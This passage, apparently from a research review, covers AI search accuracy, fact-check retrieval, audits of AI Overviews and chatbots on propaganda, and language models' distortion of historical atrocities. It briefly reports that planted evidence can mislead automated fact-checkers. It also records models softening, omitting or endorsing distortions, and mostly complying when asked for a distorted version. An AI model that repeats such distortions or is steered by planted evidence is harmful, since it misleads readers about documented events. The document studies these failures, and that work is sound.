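Google (2025) announced in June that it would stop displaying ClaimReview in search results, along with six other kinds of markup. It said that people did not commonly use these displays and that they no longer added significant value. In September it also removed ClaimReview from Search Console, the service that shows website owners how their pages perform in search.

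A critical article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) pointed out that the labels had received four billion impressions and that Google got the fact-checks for free. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because an impression is counted when a label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it.

Developers can still search Google's database of fact-checks, by text or by image, through the service described in Google's *Fact Check Tools API*. It covers the same fact-checks as Fact Check Explorer, a public search tool. Publishers can still submit markup, which Google stores in a public data feed. The developer of an AI search tool could therefore look up each claim before the model answers.

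In January 2025 Google told the European Union that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos or use them in ranking, according to a letter reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The June announcement didn't change how Google ranks pages. Under this policy, a verdict of "false" doesn't lower a page's rank in the results an AI answer may draw from.

### Giving a model the fact-checks

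In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a database of fact-checks could improve AI answers. They asked 15 models to judge more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked information.

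Answering from memory, the standard models scored an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but two Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

The researchers then built a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, each reduced to a short summary ending with the verdict. The system retrieved the three, six or nine summaries most similar to each claim and gave them to the model. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90. The right summary was among the first three for 96% of the claims.

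DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their experiment supports this for claims that someone has already checked, but the task was close to a lookup because the prompt contained PolitiFact's verdict and the system searched with the exact statement PolitiFact had checked. Reworded claims could score lower. Using six verdicts also makes models answering from memory look worse than a true-or-false test would, since the line between neighbouring verdicts is a matter of judgement.

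The quality of the documents searched matters as much as the search method. In the RAGuard test, models became less accurate when given Reddit posts, whereas the models described here became much more accurate when given fact-checks.

Ordinary web search often misses fact-checks that are online. GPT-4o with search cited the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 44%. Some answers may have used the article without citing it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer search tools may do better.

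Claims without a fact-check are harder because the system has to judge the evidence itself. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tested models on 400 claims, and all the selected models were right on only 85 (21%). Each model's own accuracy was higher, because one mistake by any model excluded a claim. In *ClaimDB* (2026), 30 models checked claims against large databases, and 17 scored below 55% accuracy. They were also bad at recognising when the data couldn't settle a claim, a serious weakness for a system that might have to compile a death toll from incomplete registers. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted evidence can mislead automated fact-checkers as well.

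### Answers before and after a fact-check

A published correction helps users of AI assistants only if the assistants' answers reflect it. In an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) examined this by asking several assistants about false claims and fake images circulating online, before and after publishing its own fact-checks. It queried the models through their developer APIs, so the public apps may answer differently.

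The charity listed 39 major errors, 33 from before it published its fact-checks and 6 from after. ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini all made errors before publication. Many of the errors were about pictures and videos. Some models accepted AI-generated images as real, and others gave the wrong place or date for real footage. Models also made errors about written claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, falsely answered that the King had intervened in London's affairs.

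The table shows four cases in which an error survived the fact-check and two in which the list contains no later error.

| Image or video | What it really was | Wrong before the fact-check | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth from the Artemis II mission | AI-generated | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Unite the Kingdom march of May 2026 | The march of September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
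| Human chain around an Iranian power plant | Fake | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| Cost of living protest | AI-generated | Grok | Grok |
| Moon crater with Earth behind it | Fake | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None listed |
| Crowds of Muslims praying in London | AI-generated | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok | None listed |

The other two later errors were of different kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, when only the caption was wrong. Grok wrongly answered that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

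The fall from 33 errors to 6 suggests that corrections often reach AI answers, and some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's own article. But Full Fact didn't publish the total number of claims it tested, so the error rate is unknown. Other news outlets may also have corrected the same claims. Answers can also change by chance. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Retesting claims that nobody had corrected would show how much of the improvement came from the fact-checks.

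Some errors survived even after a correction was published. The list doesn't show whether the search missed the correction or the model found it and disregarded it.

Images are a particular problem for text matching. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks in their data depend on something visible only in a picture or video. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks, so the 15% share could grow.

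### When a quotation passes for support

A fact-check has to repeat a false claim to refute it, and a retriever that measures similarity doesn't distinguish that repetition from any other copy of the claim.

A fact-checker's article on the Orlav blog might open with "According to a popular blog, the operators released the water on purpose and nobody died" and give the evidence against the blog several paragraphs later. When software cuts the article into passages, the opening and the evidence may end up in different ones. The opening more closely matches a question about what happened in 1957, so the model may receive the blog's claims without the evidence against them.

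Later checks could make this worse. A grounding check that looks for one supporting sentence could find it in the quotation, and a system that counts agreeing sources could count the fact-check as agreeing with the blog. An inquest record that quotes the ministry's statement before rejecting it can be misread in the same way.

Databases of fact-checks can also contain false claims without their corrections. In the data for the matching competition, each entry has one field for the claim and another for the article's title. The claim field of one German entry contains only "Germany is an occupied country", a false claim that a fact-checker had reviewed. A model given only that field would receive the claim from a fact-checking organisation with nothing to mark it as false.

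DeVerna and colleagues avoided this by ending every summary with PolitiFact's verdict, so the claim and the verdict always appeared together. ClaimReview makes it possible to pair them on the open web because it marks both the claim and the verdict. The experiments described here did not measure how often an AI search tool mistakes a quotation for support, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Claims that nobody has checked

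Even perfect matching helps only with claims that someone has already checked. This limit affects new claims most, because fact-checkers need time to investigate them. Google also warns of a further delay between when markup is submitted and when it appears in its products. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, but they expect that models might do worse on it.

Many claims never get a fact-check. Huang and colleagues estimated that checking a false article with an AI agent costs 3 to 169 times as much as generating one. Some articles in their test cited real institutions for claims that the agent couldn't settle without experts or unpublished data. Such articles can also look important enough to be checked first, which leaves less time for other claims.

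Fact-checking organisations are short of money. Full Fact (2025) warned that many fact-checkers around the world might not survive. UTS reported that the future of AAP FactCheck, an Australian service, was uncertain beyond the end of 2026, when its contract with Meta expires. Losing fact-checkers would do the most harm in languages that already have few fact-checks. The 583 Thai claims in the competition's database could cover only a tiny part of what people write in Thai. Matching Thai claims to English fact-checks helps only when the story also circulates in English or an English-language fact-checker has taken it up.

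### Who decides

Using a fact-checker's verdict also means accepting that fact-checker's judgement, and some users will reject a verdict because of its source. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models with web search mostly cited sites with high reliability ratings, but that these sites leaned left, judging by who shares them on Twitter. The lean remained when they left out PolitiFact. They could not tell whether it came from the models, the search system or the range of reliable sources available.

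According to Google, any publisher can add ClaimReview markup to a fact-checking article, so a ministry could label its own denial of the Orlav disaster as a fact-check. The labels in Google's search results came from organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network or a similar body had verified. To apply the public feed automatically, a developer needs a similar list of accepted publishers and a rule for when two of them reach different verdicts on the same claim.

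## How accurate public AI search tools are on false claims

Companies disclose little about which checks run inside their search products, so outsiders test the finished answers. The outsiders' results vary widely, largely because their tests ask different questions and define failure differently. Some auditors ask about whatever people are searching for that day, and others ask only about falsehoods that a government has spread. Some count false answers as failures, and others count answers that the cited pages don't support.

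### Google's AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews for 40 days, from 13 March to 21 April 2026, from one location in Virginia. Each day they typed Google's trending queries into a browser with no search history. They did not pick hard or misleading questions. Just over half the queries were about sports and another 15% about entertainment, so the results may not apply to less popular questions about history.

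The researchers' software compared each claim in the Overviews with the pages cited for it and gave it one of five labels.

| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m., which was the previous year's time |
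| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but one page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the pages describe a flight past it |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on AXS, a seller that no cited page names |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% that the researchers count as unsupported. The largest group, which they call "omitted", consists of statements in the Overview that are missing from the cited pages. The audit could not detect when an Overview left out something important from its sources, so an Overview on the Orlav dam that described the repairs but not the deaths could get a perfect score.

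The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%, because the software did not read social media posts or videos, which Overviews often cite. Even if those sources supported every claim they could have, 5.3% of claims would still be unsupported. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly marked as unsupported because the pages had changed by the time the software read them. Two people checked a sample of 100 labels and agreed with 98. The other two were too favorable to Google.

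Claims about health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%) were supported most often. Google showed an Overview for only 7.5% of political queries, so people searching for a contested political subject often got only the list of links.

When a query brought up a Google AI Overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. An audit that asks each question once therefore measures one of many possible answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found inconsistencies between the Overview and the featured snippet, a highlighted extract from a web page, on the same results page.

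### What better sources can and can't fix

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using Lin and colleagues' merged list of expert ratings. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first-page results beside them. Much of the gap probably reflects user-generated content such as social media posts, which made up 14% of the Overviews' links and 41% of the first-page results. Many sites had no score. The gap disappeared on a different measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites.

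Aral, Li and Zuo had reported the opposite in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), finding that the sites cited in Overviews were less credible on average than those in ordinary results. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). The choice of rater probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues switched to MBFC's scores and still found that Overviews cited more credible sites. Aral and colleagues also used a fixed set of benchmark questions and earlier data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

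A site's credibility was largely unrelated to how accurately Overviews reported its content, which is the more important result for source rating. For example, cited sports pages had slightly higher credibility scores than cited health pages (0.75 and 0.74), but Overviews reported the health pages more faithfully.

If the two are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose that a cited page is right with probability *a* and that the Overview reports it faithfully with probability *f*:

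$$P(\text{claim is true and supported})\approx a\times f$$

In the audit, the share of supported claims, *f*, was 0.89. If better source ratings raised *a* from 0.90 to 0.98 (both invented figures), the result would rise from 0.80 to 0.87. Perfect sources would raise it only to 0.89. Raising it further would require a separate check of the answer against the cited text. Some unsupported claims are true, so the share of true claims would be higher than these figures.

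Xu and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages were right, so their audit measures *f* and gives only an indirect sign of *a*.

### Correct answers without support

The New York Times and Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard for language models. The trade publication Search Engine Land reports that Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026.

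Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second, after Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model, according to The Decoder. Only 39% of the later Overviews were both correct and supported, which Oumi calls "fully trustworthy".

Oumi's 56% is a share of whole answers, while the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found is a share of single claims, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, and one unsupported claim is enough for the whole answer to count as unsupported. Of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure.

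Search Engine Land calculated that tens of millions of Google's answers an hour may be wrong, based on five trillion searches a year and assuming that every search produces an Overview. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 13.7% of searches, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million an hour, or fewer if ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

Earlier products did worse. tairc's *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2023 audit of four generative search engines in which citations fully supported an average of 51.5% of the sentences. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which ChatGPT Search was "confidently wrong" in 146 of 200 attempts to identify the sources of quotations. These tests used different tasks and scoring, so they can't show exactly how much the products have improved.

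### Four assistants on claims that fact-checkers had settled

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested chat assistants in the second half of 2025. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They reworded the claims to make the assistants less likely to find the articles the claims came from.

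The researchers put each claim to each assistant in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who already believed it. They used the assistants' public websites with search switched on. They measured how credible the cited sites were, mostly by MBFC's ratings, and whether the cited pages supported the statements in the answer.

| Assistant | Sources cited per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Answers citing a disinformation site | Statements supported by the cited pages |
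|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

Perplexity did best on every measure of source quality, partly because it cited so few pages. Only about 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but with 20 sources per answer, 15% of its answers cited at least one disinformation site. Laboratory tests have shown that one false document can change an answer. Qwen Chat seldom cited non-credible sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer were based on them.

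The war in Ukraine was one of the worst topics. The assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on it, roughly three-quarters of them from Russian propaganda outlets. On local claims, three of the assistants cited a lower share of credible sources than on any other topic, and all four based fewer of their statements on credible sources. Answers about a little-known valley would probably be poorly sourced too.

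GPT-4o cited non-credible sites more often for users who believed the claim (2.7%) than for those checking it (1.8%), but the margins of error overlap. A much higher share of GPT-5's sources were credible in the 58 conversations where it switched to a slower "thinking" mode (85.8% compared with 69.8%). The switch was automatic, so those questions may have differed from the rest.

The study did not score whether the assistants reached the right verdict, so it can't show which one is most accurate. It also probably makes them look better than they would on new falsehoods, since every claim already had a published fact-check. About 89% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site. The researchers counted all government websites as credible, so the ministry's denial of the Orlav disaster would count as a credible source.

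### Falsehoods spread by governments

In mid-July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots respond to state propaganda. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

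Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, 30 questions based on false claims. An answer passed only if it began by correcting the falsehood, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the false claim.

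NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, using a looser test. A page of results failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search results, but the AI summaries above the results in Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo failed more often than the results below them. The test favors ordinary search because a page passed if just one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if few people would click that link.

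Google's AI summaries corrected most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers are based on search results. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The test can't show how often ordinary users get false answers, since it used only falsehoods and half of its questions assumed they were true. But people who have just read that Ukraine bombed a monastery may well search for the reason, so the result matters for them. The test also covers only 15 stories, in English. NPR cites a recent study in *Nature* that found models answered more favourably about China's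 government in Chinese than in English, so the same test in another language might produce worse results.

Chatbots did much better here than models did in Shah and Ozgur's invented webs, where a false article always came first in the search results and nobody had published a rebuttal. NPR's stories all had fact-checks by the time of the test, and some were months old. NewsGuard's audits test claims in the month they are spreading. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten such claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard warns in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different answers, partly because corrections have appeared. Corrections don't always work. Several models gave misinformation to Full Fact even after it had written about the claims.

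Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR's data fit this for Claude, which cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed. The Orlav question is an extreme example of the conditions Wack describes, with three pages repeating a denial, two obscure records contradicting it and no fact-check.

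### Conspiracy theories in Google's AI Overviews

An Overview can also mislead without endorsing a false claim, by presenting it as one side of a debate. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, September 2026) reports a study of this kind of false balance by researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia. They collected the first page of Google results for one week in January 2026 and compared neutral searches with ones that a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

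The study covered two conspiracy theories. The "chemtrails" theory, which dates from the 1990s, holds that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to modify the weather or climate. The newer theory treats "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, as a plot to monitor and control residents. Overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate, and some promoted conspiratorial beliefs even while debunking the theory.

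Most Overviews for conspiratorial searches rejected the theory, but often with little more than a statement that it was misinformation. The researchers argue that readers also need the facts and reasoning. One Overview linked to a book on Amazon by a prominent conspiracy theorist. Ordinary search results also linked to Facebook posts and YouTube videos that promoted the theories.

The difference is likely because chemtrail claims have been rebutted for decades and Google demoted misleading results about them after criticism in 2015. This is a guess, since the study covers only two theories. Google replied that Overviews, like ordinary search, try to match web content to the words of the query. That would help explain why a loaded search can produce a slanted answer.

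### The German ruling on liability

Google has long denied being a publisher. Kasianenko and colleagues expect this denial to become harder to maintain as Google moves from links to direct answers. In June 2026 a court in Munich found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, which Google's own model writes (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The ruling does not settle how other courts will treat such answers.

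Liability also works only if someone sues. A company that loses business because of a false Overview has a reason to do so, but there may be nobody who can bring a case over a false account of a 1957 flood.

### Whether citations and warnings help readers

Few readers seem to check the pages that AI answers cite, though doing so would reduce the harm from errors. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

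Even irrelevant citations can make people trust an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice in March 2024. The answers came from GPT-4 and were cut to three sentences at most. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or five citations. Some groups got links that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. People then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

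People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Moving the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking, so even fewer may have read a cited page. Participants rated answers lower when they had checked the citations, and they trusted answers with random links they had checked no more than answers with no links. Checking may have exposed the bad links, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation.

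The experiment measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) came closer to testing that by giving people an AI system's verdict on a claim together with the evidence. Participants reported using the evidence more than anything else, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it claimed to be. Overall, they reported using it 67.8% of the time.

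That is encouraging only if the evidence is good. The documents in the experiment did not name their sources, so some participants judged them by style, especially by whether they contained statistics. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested also gave weight to impossible statistics. A false historical account with a precise but invented death toll could therefore persuade both the model and the reader.

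Warnings in an answer may come too late to help. NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. The answer attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that the story lacked official confirmation. Wack told NPR that such a caveat was better than nothing, but that readers had to get through several repetitions of the falsehood to reach it.

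A general notice that AI answers can be wrong applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers pick out the wrong ones. A warning that the cited sources disagree, or that only one website supports a claim, would be more useful, but the system would first have to detect the problem.

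## What these methods do with historical fact

Most of the tests described so far used questions with one short answer or claims from recent news, so they miss some of the ways accounts of the past can go wrong. Here, historical distortion means any account that denies, softens, omits or falsely balances documented facts about the past. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO, defines distortion more narrowly, as an intentional effort to excuse or minimise the Holocaust. A chatbot's answer can have the same effect on a reader without anyone intending it.

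In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans reported using chatbots to learn about the Holocaust (Makhortykh, 2026, *The Mnemonic Paradox*).

### How often models distort contested events

For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. They wrote two short accounts of each event, one following mainstream scholarship and one following a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. One event is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Soviet Union. The distorted account describes it as a small industrial accident.

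A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five mid-sized models responded to all 5,500 requests. They had no search tool or retrieved documents, so the results show what models write from their training alone and may not hold for AI search. Three other models then judged whether each response was closer to the scholarly account, and the majority decided. A second run of the test used requests that asked for the distorted version, such as a post defending a country against "false accusations".

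| Model | Non-factual, neutral request | Non-factual, distorted version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The middle column is the better guide to the risk for people who search for an event, because they usually want to know what happened. The right-hand column mostly measures whether a model writes what the user asks for, which is a real weakness but less relevant to them.

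The judges also graded how the non-factual responses failed. Only 0.8% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures and 4.2% of Mistral's endorsed the distortion outright. Between 71.5% and 86.3% of each model's failures softened or omitted the central facts, or presented the two accounts as equally valid (false balance). As an example of softening, Ortu and colleagues give "agricultural difficulties" for a famine that a state had caused. GPT-4.1 mini mostly softened and omitted (54.5% of its failures), while false balance was most common in Grok 3 mini's failures (44.7%). For neutral requests, GPT-4.1 mini endorsed a distortion in about one response in a thousand and softened or omitted the central facts in about one in 16.

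Failure rates varied widely with the kind of request. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact-checks, structured records and textbook chapters. The debate requests asked for both sides, which partly explains their rate. Short texts, including the summaries above search results, also leave little room for the facts that a distortion omits.

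Failure rates also varied by country. Models failed on 38.4% of requests about Guinea, compared with 11.4% for Germany and 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do better on events with extensive documentation and international agreement, and worse on events with little documentation in English. Iran had the highest rate, 52.7%, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event.

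The dataset has other limits. No professional historians took part, and the researchers relied mostly on English-language or Western scholarship. Seven countries supply 84.2% of the events. Five graduate students checked a sample of 30 responses, and the judges agreed with the students' majority 86.2% of the time. The judges gave the same grade for the kind of failure only 59.2% of the time, so the split between omission and false balance is less certain than the overall rates.

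A model was asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957. The request didn't name the accident, Kyshtym, and the model invented a dam breach that swept away villages and killed hundreds. A search tool that found an accurate page on Kyshtym would probably have prevented this, and a grounding check would have flagged the false dam breach.

### Audits of chatbots and search engines on atrocities

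Specialists have written their own questions to test models on mass atrocities. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) asked five models nine yes-or-no questions about each of four atrocities, in English and one other language. The questions drew on deniers' claims, such as the claim that the Holodomor, the famine Soviet policy caused in Ukraine in 1932–33, had natural causes.

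| Atrocity | Second language | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | Ukrainian | 2 of 90 |
| Holocaust | German | 5 of 90 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | French | 10 of 90 |
| Cambodian genocide | Khmer | 20 of 100 |

Of the 20 wrong answers about Cambodia, 18 were in Khmer. Some blamed Vietnam for the killings by the Khmer Rouge, the movement that ruled Cambodia at the time. The model Mixtral could hardly answer in Khmer. Khmer makes up about 0.12% of web content and English about 20%, which probably explains some of the gap between the two languages. But Ukrainian makes up only 0.44%, and the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English, so the fame of the event must matter too.

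Most of the errors about Rwanda came from one question about Théoneste Bagosora, whom many consider the mastermind of the genocide. The UN tribunal convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy to commit it, and only two of the ten answers got this right. Critics of Rwanda's government cite the lack of a conspiracy conviction as evidence that nobody planned the genocide. That argument is misleading, but a filter that removed every true fact deniers use would make the answers less accurate.

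Older chatbots did far worse. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) analysed 666 answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, collected in September 2023 from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was right only about half the time. In English, Bard and ChatGPT got about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust right, but they were less accurate on less-known episodes. None of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct. In response to more than half the questions, Bard added false claims, including quotations from invented witnesses.

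Companies have since replaced all three systems, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The pattern of errors has outlasted those systems. Both audits found more errors on less-known events and in some languages with less text online, and the results of HistoricalMisinfo suggest the same. In 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reported that the leading chatbots rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English, according to tests by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

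Search engines can also give very different accounts of the same event. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2022), in *Memory, counter-memory and denialism*, searched for "Holodomor" in Latin and Cyrillic letters on four search engines in February 2020 and May 2021. Pages denying that the famine was a crime were most common on the Russian search engine Yandex. For the Cyrillic spelling, such pages made up 5 of Yandex's 15 distinct top results in 2020 and 4 of 13 in 2021. Makhortykh, in *Hey, Google, is it what the Holocaust looked like?*, found Holocaust denial, antisemitic content and wrongly attributed pictures among image search results.

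### Searching archives

Retrieval can correct a model's account of the past only if it finds good historical documents, and old documents are hard to find with modern words. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) built a retrieval system for historians. When they searched with the vocabulary of the 1970s, it retrieved nothing from the 1950s.

Similarity scores were also a poor guide to what a historian needs. When the researchers had a language model rate the relevance of the retrieved passages, the rank correlation between its ratings and the similarity scores was only 0.275. Keyword search and embedding search found mostly different sources, so the system uses both.

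HistoRAG divides the period into time windows and balances the sources across them so that one decade doesn't crowd out the others. Suppose the Orlav index holds the inquest record and the government's communiqué from 1957, a history from the 1990s, and the blog and its copies from the 2020s. If the prompt has three places, one for each window, the system would choose the communiqué, the history and the blog, the closest match in each window. Ranking by similarity alone would have chosen the blog and two of its copies. The system would include the inquest record only if the 1950s window had two places, and the model would still have to decide between the inquest and the communiqué.

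A catalogue could help with that decision, because archives usually record who issued a document and when. *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives* (2025) compares several ways of using this metadata to retrieve or rerank documents.

Many archives are also closed to ordinary search tools. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) uses newspapers from the Cantonal and University Library of Lausanne, but rights restrictions prevented the researchers from publishing the full collection. Readers may not find even the material that institutions put online. Makhortykh notes in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that search engines do not necessarily rank memorial institutions first, and that other sites are often better at search optimisation.

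### Source ratings and official accounts

Developers have mostly tested source ratings, voting and contradiction checks on health, trivia and news. Claims about how these methods would handle contested history are therefore largely inferences from how they work, with some support from the audits.

Source priors can favour official denials, such as the communiqué (passage F) in the Orlav example. HistoricalMisinfo contains real cases of this problem, since many of its distorted accounts come from governments. China's government, for instance, described its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a successful "self-defensive counterattack".

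Official sources can also exaggerate. Demographers' estimates of Holodomor deaths range from about 3.9 to 4.5 million, though some Ukrainian scholars put the number much higher. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa found that search results often gave more than 10 million, which scholars have criticised as inflated. Some of these results were Ukrainian embassy pages, and another was the German Wikipedia. A prior that gives more weight to government sites and reference works would have favoured the inflated number.

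A developer could try to fix this by giving a lower prior to any document in which an organisation defends its own conduct. With a prior of 0.40, the communiqué would score 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 and fall out of the top three, while the inquest would keep its score of 0.63. But giving a low rating to everything from an interested party would also push down some of the best evidence historians have, such as the Wannsee Protocol, the perpetrators' own record of a 1942 meeting at which Nazi leaders discussed the "Final Solution".

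How far to trust an interested party depends on the claim. A ministry's report that its own dam killed hundreds would be strong evidence, but its report that nobody died would be weak evidence. Giving each type of source a single trust score misses this difference.

### Voting after censorship

When a system decides what is true by a vote among sources, copying distorts the result, and censorship can produce copies across a whole country. If fifty state newspapers had printed the Orlav communiqué, a system might count fifty sources for the denial.

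Sources that omit an event have a subtler effect on these methods. The Holodomor was a taboo subject in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. RA-RAG ignores sources that have no answer, so it would not count Soviet books that omit the famine as votes against it. But the true account would then rest on a few sources, such as the Ukrainian émigrés who continued to discuss the famine abroad. MIRAGE rejects a set of claims if they all come from one website, so it might discard the true account if those few sources were all on one site.

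The audits suggest that voting would work in some real cases. Even among Yandex's Cyrillic results on the Holodomor, pages denying the crime were a minority, so a majority vote would have rejected them. The risk is greater for events that few pages cover. A developer could count all publications under one censor as a single source, but someone would first have to identify those publications.

### What contradiction checks miss

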